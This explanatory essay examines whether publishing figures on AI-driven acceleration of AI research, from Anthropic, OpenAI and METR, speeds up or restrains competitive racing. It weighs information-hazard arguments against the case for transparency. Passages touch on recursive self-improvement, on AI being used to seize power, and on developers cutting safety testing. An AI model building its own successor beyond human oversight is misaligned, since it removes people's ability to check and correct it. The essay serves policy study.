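# Does transparency about AI research acceleration fuel or dampen racing?

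## What AI research acceleration is and what disclosing it means

AI research acceleration is the speedup in AI progress that comes from using AI systems to do AI research and engineering. It is already happening at the frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that train some of the world's most capable AI models. Their engineers hand much of their programming to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and their researchers use the same agents to run and analyse experiments. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much this helps them. People who fear the consequences of very fast AI progress disagree about whether publishing such figures is wise. Some expect the figures to make companies and governments hurry, while others expect them to help companies and governments respond proportionately and restrain one another.

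Much of the worry concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses the term only for the complete version, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. They wrote that Anthropic has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

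### How AI systems take part in AI research

Building a model takes both engineering and scientific work. Engineers write the code for experiments, watch training runs for crashes, fix bugs and assemble data. Scientists choose hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain odd results and decide who gets computing power. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, draws this division. At the time, AI was most useful for the engineering. One participant from a frontier developer had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Staff often start using a new model before its public release, a practice known as internal deployment, so outsiders may never have seen the model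 doing the work.

AI systems have since begun designing experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

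Choosing what to try next has proved harder to delegate to AI. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a research session off course, and asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of its model Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is good evidence that successive models are improving, but the 64% is weak evidence that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because the 129 moments were selected for their mistakes.

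When AI does AI research, progress can compound because a better model does more of the work on the next one, which then arrives sooner. But returns also diminish, since researchers find the easy improvements first. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total effort spent so far makes the software more than twice as efficient. The same chips can then run more than twice as many automated researchers, so the next doubling takes less time than the last. If doubling the effort less than doubles efficiency, growth slows down even though the research is fully automated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation, if current estimates of these returns hold and no other bottleneck appears. By the same analysis, the gains from automation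 have not reached the threshold for such runaway growth, though newer systems are probably getting close.

### Share of work, productivity and rate of progress

Figures on acceleration measure at least three different things: what share of the work AI does, how much more each researcher gets done, and how much faster models improve overall. One of these can be large while another is small.

An AI system that writes 90% of a team's code might speed up overall progress by about 15%. Suppose each improvement to the team's models used to take 100 hours of labour, 50 for writing code and 50 for choosing and interpreting experiments. The team now spends 10 hours writing the remaining code and checking the AI's work, so an improvement takes 60 hours, and labour productivity has risen by a factor of 100/60, or about 1.7. But the team also needs chips to test its ideas, and the AI does not supply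 them. If labour and computing power matter equally, a standard simple assumption is that research output grows with the square root of each. Software then improves √1.7, or about 1.3, times as fast. Models also improve because companies train them on more hardware, and that growth continues at its old rate. If software and hardware each contributed half of past progress, the new overall rate is 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.15 times the old one.

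The first step of the example is an instance of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck as engineers produced more code.

The same arithmetic can be used to work back from faster progress to the gain in research labour behind it, and the results are more alarming. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considered a company whose models are improving twice as fast overall because of AI. Its software progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widened this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, then squared it to get a gain in research labour of 4 to 9 times. Because improvements also get harder to find when a company uses them up faster, she guessed that the present gain is nearer 10 times.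 Anthropic staff, asked informally, put it at about 12.

### What the developers have reported

Anthropic's figures come mostly from *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI published two pieces on 6 September 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave no speedup figure but wrote that internal results led him to expect that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. The companion post, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), contains the numbers.

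| Source and date of figure | Figure | What it measures | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | over 80% | Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote | A share of work, with no direct bearing on speed |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8× | Code merged per day by the typical engineer, against 2024 | Counts lines, whatever their worth |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | about 4× | Median estimate by 130 research staff of their own output with Mythos Preview, against no AI | Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower |
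| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 52× | How much faster Mythos Preview made a small piece of training code run | Depends on how slow the code was at the start |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 | Eight-hour days of agent running time per day of human labour | Counts time spent, not results |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | over $600 and over $7,000 | Daily AI use, at list prices, by the median researcher and the one at the 90th percentile | Measures an input |

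None of these measures the overall rate of progress. The 52× figure is the easiest to misread, and Anthropic warned against treating it as a real-world training speedup. The test is useful for comparing models with each other and with people. A year earlier Claude Opus 4 had managed about 3× on it, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but noted that its computing power had also grown and that overall progress would probably lag behind its metrics. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had still needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but failing 75% of complex coding tasks in inference,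 the running of finished models.

Staff estimates deserve particular caution. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Speed also differs from value, since an agent may finish in minutes a job that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. METR (2026) tried to separate the two in its own survey. In a July note, METR (2026) observed that the eightfold rise in code affects research only to the extent that code matters relative to everything else. Anthropic then put its overall research gain "well short of" a factor of two.

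METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best available estimate of the overall rate of acceleration. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a composite of capability benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

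The doubling is not settled, for two reasons. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, and IFP, an American policy institute, pointed out that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August. Also, not every speedup comes from automated research. Epoch AI analyzed four capability measures and found that three had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

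### Why experts read the same evidence differently

Better data may not settle the disagreement about where research automation leads. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. Some imagined an explosion, in which the productivity gain climbs from 20% to tenfold and then a hundredfold, and faster research soon removes whatever had been slowing it. In a variant called a fizzle, automation spreads just as widely, but each unit of research yields too little to sustain the feedback loop. Others expected Amdahl's law to hold across a whole company, with AI writing code and running experiments but the overall speedup limited by the need for people to devise the research programmes. A further group expected an expanding pie, in which each advance in automation reveals some new task that only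 humans can do, so progress may be very fast while people remain central to it.

Sceptics and enthusiasts can each fit evidence that seems to favour the other side into their own view. If AI does a rising share of research tasks, sceptics reply that these tasks are the ones that are easy to specify and check, so the company is only approaching the next obstacle faster. Enthusiasts blame a model's failures on the software tools around it, which they expect somebody to fix soon. Forecasts are correspondingly far apart. In a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the median probability that AI would soon compress six years of progress into two was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among generalists with strong forecasting records. Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028, according to *The Economics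 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

People interpret a disclosed figure, such as 3.1 agent-days per human day, differently depending on how they expect AI progress to unfold. An investor who expects explosive progress and a minister who expects a plateau may make opposite decisions based on the same table. Toner and colleagues nevertheless wanted companies to release more information, because the alternative was to depend on patchy, voluntary announcements.

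### Transparency and racing

Transparency about acceleration means disclosing facts about research progress to others, and disclosures vary in content, audience and delay. A company can reveal that a speedup exists, how large it is, or how it was achieved, and only the last would show competitors how to reproduce it. It can inform the public, regulators, rival developers, or outside evaluators bound by confidentiality, though anything it tells the public also reaches its rivals. It can disclose a change soon after it happens inside the company or much later.

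METR's work at Anthropic involved all three. The public learned of the speedup and its approximate size a week after the visit ended. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Audiences also received different accounts of the speedup's size. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version that METR read, it gave a central estimate just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. The public did not learn until November, from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

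Racing means developing faster, or with less care, than one would choose if rivals were not doing the same. A developer can race by adding speed, for instance by moving chips from customers to research, by cutting safety, for instance by shortening the tests before internal deployment, or by doing both. A company that would behave the same way without competitors is not racing, even if it is moving fast. Nobody observes what a developer would have done alone, though, so the comparison in this definition cannot be made directly.

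The argument that transparency fuels racing is that a credible figure for the speedup persuades people who had been unsure about automated research. Before publication, it is one speculative bet among many. Afterwards, investors, rivals and defence ministries know that it works and roughly how much they stand to gain. A lagging company that learns the leader has doubled its research speed can expect to fall further behind each month, and the quickest way to save time is to skip safety work. A government that had treated AI as an industry begins to treat it as a weapons programme. None of them needs to know the method, because knowing that one exists is enough to justify funding the search for it. Money and national prestige are hard to withdraw once committed, and the publisher cannot undo the disclosure. Voters may eventually ask for caution, but by then the speedup may have compounded several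 times.

The opposing argument is that secrecy mainly keeps the facts from the people who might slow things down. Frontier developers are already automating their research, use similar tools and compete for the same staff, so they learn little from a published figure. Legislators, safety researchers and voters have no such access. Rivals without figures have to guess, and a prudent rival guesses high, so accurate disclosure can calm them as well as alarm them. Disclosure also makes mutual restraint possible, because no company will slow down on condition that others do the same if it can't see whether they have. OpenAI argued that AI needs to be governed democratically, and that this requires an informed public debate about how the most capable systems are developing inside the companies. Without disclosure, research could accelerate enormously and nobody outside would notice until its products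 were already in use, which Toner and colleagues described as a possible strategic surprise.

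## How news of a speedup can draw in money, rivals and governments

News of a speedup changes the pace of AI research only if people act differently after hearing it. An investor who had doubted that automated research worked might back a startup she would have turned down. A rival company might give its research agents more chips, and a ministry might draft a national programme. The whole field speeds up if these decisions bring in researchers and computing power that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

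News of a speedup can fail to draw in money for several reasons. An investor might consider putting $600 million into automated research that would return $5 billion if it succeeded. At a 10% chance of success, the expected return is $500 million, so she declines. If a credible announcement raises the chance to 20%, the expected return is $1 billion, and she invests. Someone who already put the chance at 50% would have invested anyway, so the news matters only to investors whose decision was close. It can also put them off by showing that the leader is far ahead. If a newcomer could now hope for only $2 billion, the expected return at a 20% chance is $400 million, and she declines.

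In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed the company's board that he wanted to release a language model that people could run on their own computers, partly because doing so "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email, which Willison reproduced on his blog, was about a product, but a research announcement could discourage newcomers in the same way.

Extra money may also do little to speed up progress. Under the square-root assumption used earlier, a field that gained 20% more researchers but no more chips would improve its software about 10% faster, because √1.2 is about 1.1. Its models would improve only about 5% faster overall. If few people have the right skills, new money at first mostly raises their pay.

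### Attention hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. One type is the attention hazard, in which the "mere drawing of attention" to a particularly potent idea or piece of data increases risk, even though it is already known. Anyone who wants to do harm has a vast number of methods to search through, and public worry about one of them narrows the search. For example, a country that talks constantly about defending itself against viruses may be telling its enemies that viral weapons are promising.

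Leaking a method is a different problem, which Bostrom called a data hazard. His examples were the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. He also described idea hazards, where a competent developer can work out the details from the general idea. Sometimes a demonstration is enough. Once one country has shown that a nuclear bomb is possible, another is more likely to succeed in building one.

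The code and training recipes behind a research speedup would be data in this sense. A statement that a company's models now improve twice as fast contains no recipe, but it may still be an idea hazard if it reaches someone who didn't know such a gain was possible, and an attention hazard if it reaches a laboratory that knew but was working on something else. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment kept the recipes private, but competitors could still read that the gain was about twofold.

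Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable and search harder for it. Anthropic let other developers know there was something worth finding when it gave its reason for the redactions.

Bostrom's remarks on military research show how governments might get drawn in. Suppose a country is far ahead in weaponry but can keep only about one generation of weapons secret from its enemies. If it develops new generations faster, they also leak faster, so both sides get more destructive weapons sooner but the country's lead doesn't grow. Bostrom suggested that such a country might do best to advance at the slowest pace that preserves an acceptable lead. His paper catalogues possible harms without estimating how common or serious they are, so it gives a reason to think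 an announcement could fuel a race but no evidence that announcements usually do.

### The case for silence

Around 2023, many people who worried about AI takeover thought it safer to say little about what AI systems could do. They expected that publishing measurements of these abilities would speed up AI development and leave less time for safety research. A striking result might attract investment by revealing a commercial use, or help researchers find better designs.

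Anthropic adopted a version of this policy. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company generally did not publish research on making models more capable "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also tried to be careful about demonstrating advanced capabilities. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, but began releasing Claude only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

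In remarks that NDTV reported in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT started the arms race anyway, but that with the delay "probably the world gained a few months". He thought Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting. The estimate is his own and concerns a product release, so it is weak evidence about publishing research figures. By his account, a couple of other companies could already see how powerful the models were, so silence hid little from the closest rivals.

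Silence also hurt the people it was meant to help. One alignment researcher complained in 2023 that many in the field had not anticipated language-model agents, while capabilities researchers were actively discussing them.

### Whether warnings inspired the AI companies

Some people go further and argue that warnings about powerful AI helped create the companies now building it. Readers of the warnings learned that AI might transform the world, and some of them decided to build it. The usual example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement and was among the first to treat superintelligent AI as a serious danger. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, and that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

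*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email, released through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, in which Altman told Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk gave a more personal explanation in April 2026, when he testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Fortune (2026) reported that the remark came from a 2015 meeting at which Musk thought Page was not taking the risks of AI seriously.

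This is good evidence that OpenAI's founders feared what AI might do in the wrong hands and started the company partly for that reason. It can't show that AI would have advanced more slowly without the warnings. Google already owned DeepMind, and many of the same researchers might have done similar work there. Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky came years later, and in his May 2015 email he gave Google as the reason for haste.

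Greater attention can bring new investors to an AI company while driving away some of the old ones. According to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, the investor Peter Thiel was comfortable backing the company in 2010 partly because AI was an unfashionable bet. By late 2012 he had given up on investing more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him.

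The emails reveal more about how a rival reacts to an announcement. Musk told Altman that the whole point of announcing OpenAI was to attract top talent. He wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On the day of the launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. By February, Musk was writing that OpenAI must get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". Each company was bidding for scarce researchers because of what it expected the other to do, which largely fits the argument for silence. But the bidding started because a new competitor was hiring, and nobody had announced a speedup.

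### Christiano's case for sharing

In July 2023, Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, replied in detail to the case for silence. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued for publishing test tasks, results and frank accounts of what language-model agents did well and badly. He would also have published small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results. The center's evaluation team, ARC Evals (later METR), was more guarded when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude shortly afterwards, leaving out the transcripts and the details of the agents.

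Christiano granted that sharing information might increase investment in AI and leave less time to prepare, but he still expected it to lower risk because it would improve people's understanding more than it would speed up research. Developers who underestimate their own systems take too few precautions, and governments respond to dangerous capabilities only when they know about them. He thought realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. He put the benefits of sharing at perhaps 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, a ratio he called a wild guess.

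One reason he gave for the harm being small was that enthusiasm has diminishing returns. The people who wanted to scale up AI as fast as possible were already held back by shortages of computing power, investment and trained scientists, so a few more enthusiasts would speed up progress less than in proportion to their number. This is a good argument about researchers and chips, which take years to produce, but a weaker one about investors, who bring money that was also in short supply.

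He also expected people outside the field to learn the most, because anyone who worked with language models every day already had a feel for what they could do. Those pushing progress hardest seemed the least sensitive to published tests. This reasoning was plausible for evaluations of models that rivals could try themselves. But a company's internal research speedup is harder for competitors to observe, so they may learn more from a figure for it than from another benchmark score. How much they learn depends on how closely their own experience matches the leader's.

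Christiano's most unusual premise is that faster progress now partly pays for itself in slower progress later. If developers pick the easy improvements to agents today, fewer remain when investment rises. He guessed that bringing AI forward by one day in this way would give back half a day later on. He also guessed that a later day, when systems are more powerful and more people are working on the risks, is worth about twice as much as a day now. The world then loses one day worth 1 and regains half a day worth 2 per day, so the two sides cancel. In general, the trade breaks even when

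share of time regained × value of later time relative to time now = 1.

Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of the share between 0 and 0.9. At 0.9, the trade breaks even if later time is worth 1.1 times as much as time now. At 0.2, later time must be worth five times as much, and at zero the trade is a pure loss.

Readers challenged this argument in the comments. One argued that practice with agents now would teach developers to exploit stronger models as soon as those arrived, reducing the time regained. Another pointed out that the original argument holds only if the next jump in capability is not catastrophic, because nobody can use time regained after a catastrophe.

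The premise is also harder to apply to acceleration in 2026. Christiano noted that the share must average zero over all kinds of progress, since speeding everything up by a day brings the outcome a day closer. It tends to be positive where investment is low and negative where investment is high, although he thought it was probably positive for all software progress. In 2023 he could plausibly describe agents as neglected, but frontier developers now give automated research their full attention. If news of a speedup leads to more or better chips, his estimate of the share is well below zero, so the acceleration does more harm than it first appears to.

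He was especially relaxed about speeding up agents because he considered them an unusually safe kind of AI, which worked in steps that people could follow and used parts that people had designed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expected companies to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make them hard to audit. Frontier developers now produce practice environments in bulk, which suggests that Habryka was closer to the truth. His objection doesn't affect most of the argument, though, and Habryka still guessed that sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

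Another commenter worried that companies would compete for the highest score on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models, without naming the model. ARC Evals replied that it had reported how many agents completed each task, which also made companies hard to compare. A speedup figure for one named company lacks this protection because it identifies the company.

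### What safety researchers thought in 2023

Christiano believed that most researchers who thought about AI safety supported sharing. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, soon gathered some evidence on this. She wanted to fund better measurements of what language models could do in the real world, but worried about the unilateralist's curse: when many people could each take a risky step, the most optimistic one may take it even if the others think it harmful. So she sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for years on existential risk from AI. She told them she expected the research to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits outweighed the harm. She then asked whether they considered the project positive or negative on balance, not whether it would speed AI up.

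Of the 30 people who replied, 11 answered "positive", 14 "lean positive", four "no idea", one "lean negative" and none "negative". Their first instincts were less settled, with 16 in favour and 11 torn.

Two of the published replies raised doubts, although neither came from an opponent of the project. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI takeover, answered "no idea". He accepted that people probably needed some visibility into capabilities, but he feared that evaluations would give false reassurance and saw no workable plan for responding to dangerous capabilities once they appeared. He would have preferred immediate work on hard limits. Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on what the money paid for. To him, it seemed bad to spend $5 million training a frontier model on many game environments, but fine-tuning runs costing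 less than about $1 million were probably good.

Soares's doubt is a problem for Christiano's estimate of the benefits, because information lowers risk only if somebody can act on it. The survey is also weaker evidence than 25 favourable answers out of 30 might suggest. Cotra, who is married to Christiano, chose the sample, and one reader objected that she had a lot of influence over funding in the field and could see who gave each reply. The question was about grants for studying models in general, and the same people might have split differently over a company announcing its own speedup.

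### Reactions in 2025 and 2026

A direct test of the attention argument would need an investor or rival that changed its plans because of a published research speedup rather than a new product. The funding of the startup Recursive Superintelligence comes close to such a case. The company emerged in May 2026 with $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). Alphabet's venture fund GV and Greycroft led the round, and Nvidia and AMD's venture arm took part. These backers were paying for the prospect of AI that improves itself. The company was four months old, with fewer than 30 employees and no released product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026).

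The deal is good evidence that belief in automated research attracts capital, but poor evidence that disclosed figures created that belief. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* summarized the investment thesis as "AI is code, and now AI can code", a conclusion anyone who had used a coding agent could have reached without those figures. The round also came months before OpenAI published its figures in September and METR published its assessment in November, so neither can have caused it. Nvidia and AMD had another reason to invest, since AI startups buy chips.

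METR's assessment might have been a cleaner test, but Anthropic's shares were not publicly traded on 5 November, so there was no market price to respond. The company was due to go public about two weeks later, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) put the valuation it sought at $1.4 trillion. Investors in the offering were also weighing Anthropic's products and revenue, so the effect of the speedup cannot be isolated from the price they paid.

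Rivals' reactions are also hard to isolate. Booth (2026) reports in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing to automate AI research by August 2026. OpenAI's figures came out a month later, so they cannot have started that race, although they may have led a competitor to speed up.

Reactions to products are much easier to find than reactions to reported speedups. Amodei dated the start of the arms race to OpenAI's release of a chatbot that anyone could try. A rival can test a product and see whether customers will pay for it, but it has to take a speedup figure largely on trust.

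### Announcements as advertising

On a more cynical view, companies publicise self-improving AI because it brings in money. Salvaggio mentioned METR's report, which he said Anthropic had commissioned, and then the company's coming share sale. He also called the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it. Altman complained in January 2025 that hype on Twitter was "out of control again", but Fortune (2025) pointed out that less than three weeks earlier he had posted a six-word story there: "Near the singularity; unclear which side."

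If the cynics are right that companies announce speedups to attract capital, companies will choose their most impressive numbers, and rivals may then race against a speedup larger than the real one. The figures published in 2026 only partly fit this account. OpenAI played down its own metrics, and Anthropic gave the public a lower figure than it gave METR, when an advertiser would do the opposite. But Anthropic also had a reason to report a low number, because its own rules set an early-warning threshold for the rate of acceleration.

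An outside assessment makes exaggeration harder, but it also makes a large figure more persuasive to investors who would have discounted a company's own account. People who want AI development to slow down rely on the same credibility. Two weeks after METR released its estimate, Linch (2026) cited it in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* as evidence that the acceleration was "incredibly dangerous" and that the companies were unlikely to handle it safely.

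## Whether developers already race as hard as they can

The case for silence depends on rivals being able to develop AI faster than they do now. If they are already going as fast as they can, news of a competitor's speedup can only leave their pace unchanged or lead them to slow down, so publishing it does almost no harm.

This maximum-effort objection treats a company's speed as the smaller of two quantities:

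speed = min(speed the company wants, speed the company can manage).

Suppose a company wants 150,000 more chips for research but can get only 100,000. If a rival's announcement makes it want 200,000, it still gets 100,000. The objection holds if the news changes only what the company wants, but not if it also leads a lender to pay for more chips or a chip owner to rent some out, because the company can then get more than 100,000. The formula also leaves out the time a company can save by cutting safety work.

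### Kokotajlo's change of mind

In April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that an intense race to AGI was largely happening anyway, and that rivals would be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless" of what anyone announced. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group, defined AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He used to oppose openness because he expected it to cause such a race, which somebody would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AI to seize power.

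Kokotajlo had a separate argument about China. He expected its government to find out through spying and hacking, while the American public would not. The Manhattan Project tried hard to hide from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but it failed to hide from the Soviet Union, and Kokotajlo wrote that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. If he is right about espionage, keeping quiet achieves little even if China could be working much harder. But the comparison shows only that spies can penetrate a secret programme. It doesn't show that the Soviet Union was already working as hard as it could, so it doesn't support his claim about full effort.

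Kokotajlo said he was not confident in any of this. He also predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would keep it secret partly because they feared "competitors racing harder to catch up". If they do fear this, some of the people best placed to judge their rivals think those rivals could go faster. But leaders who wanted to avoid scrutiny could also use this fear as an excuse.

He wanted companies to keep their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, private so that terrorists could not get them. But he wanted companies to publish their internal models' test scores and their reasons for thinking those models safe, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those models. He thought this openness could put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the companies' safety arguments.

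One reader of Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* replied that these measures could speed up other developers a great deal by pointing them towards the right research, helping them raise very large investments, and letting them train their own models on the leader's outputs. The reader also pointed out a gap in the espionage argument. American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so disclosure might tell them something new.

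Another reader answered that people in the industry and investors basically know what is happening already, but that outsiders find it harder to respond because, without a credible source, they can dismiss it as hype. This reader thought the main question was whether a company would spend more on safety if its American rivals were further behind. The first reader agreed that more transparency would probably raise spending on safety, but saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would hurt that spending more than help it.

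Leaks are more of a worry with model access than with a speedup figure, which doesn't reveal how the speedup was achieved. A third reader thought rivals could guess the research direction anyway, since everyone knew the next problems were longer tasks, better memory and fewer hallucinations. The point about investment is stronger. A venture fund that specialises in AI may well know what is happening already, but much of the money for data centres comes from banks and insurers, which are further from the research.

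### Money

The leading developers have had little trouble raising money. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments when it filed to go public in October 2026, and expected to raise about $100 billion more. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt to a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power. An announcement that made investors keener on Anthropic would therefore not have sped the company up much that year.

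Lenders' confidence still affected the cost of borrowing. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic would lease. For $30 billion of that, the chip company Broadcom promised to cover most of their losses if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest protected portion, $24 billion, paid 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion paid 8.5%. On $24 billion, the difference comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise could have been worth at most that much on that portion, because the unprotected lenders were also last in line for repayment, which would itself raise their rate. News that made lenders more confident in a developer could reduce the developer's need for such guarantees, though these lenders were counting on lease payments, which depend more on revenue than on research speed.

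Investor belief matters more to the technology giants that build most of the data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after such investment, had fallen by 70% to $62 billion over twelve months, and for that quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google's parent Alphabet raised its spending forecast by $15 billion alongside the largest quarterly profit in its history, and its shares fell more than 7% (The Daily Upside, *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*, 2026). A credible research speedup could help persuade shareholders to tolerate such budgets for longer.

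The four companies' spending plans for 2026 also rose, from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July. They might have described either budget as the most they could spend. OpenAI's research figures in September had no visible effect on the plans, which stood at $720 billion to $740 billion at the end of October. But few changes were possible so late in the year, and executives were already promising larger budgets for 2027. Fitzgerald, who counts references to superintelligence in the companies' results, found none from Amazon or Google. They seem to be building mainly for paying customers, so a report about research speed may not affect their budgets much.

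### Chips, power and people

The small reduction in October came from Microsoft, which had the money but cut its spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reported in March that demand for AI capacity exceeded supply, and in a shortage part of any extra spending just raises prices. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher memory chip prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026).

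A single developer can still get more chips by outbidding others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five developers with the most computing power together had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest ran things like recommendation systems, image generators and smaller companies' models. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year, mainly for a whole data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. The deal gave Anthropic more chips without adding any to the world's supply. If news of a speedup makes a developer bid higher, that developer may accelerate a lot while the whole field accelerates much less.

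This room for growth could run out within a few years. Epoch AI supposed that the top two developers had 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled their own each year while the total tripled. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world made chips. Continuing to quadruple would require investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Few investors would pay for that unless they believed AI was about to transform the economy, so evidence of recursive self-improvement could affect chip supply more then than it does now.

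Electrical power works in a similar way. A data centre needs a site with permits and a large grid connection, and Anthropic sped up its building programme by using five sites from several developers who already controlled such places. Money can buy a connected site quickly, but creating a new one takes longer. For anyone who expects the critical stage of automated research to come within a year, the larger concern is therefore what an announcement leads people to do with the chips they already have, rather than what it leads them to build.

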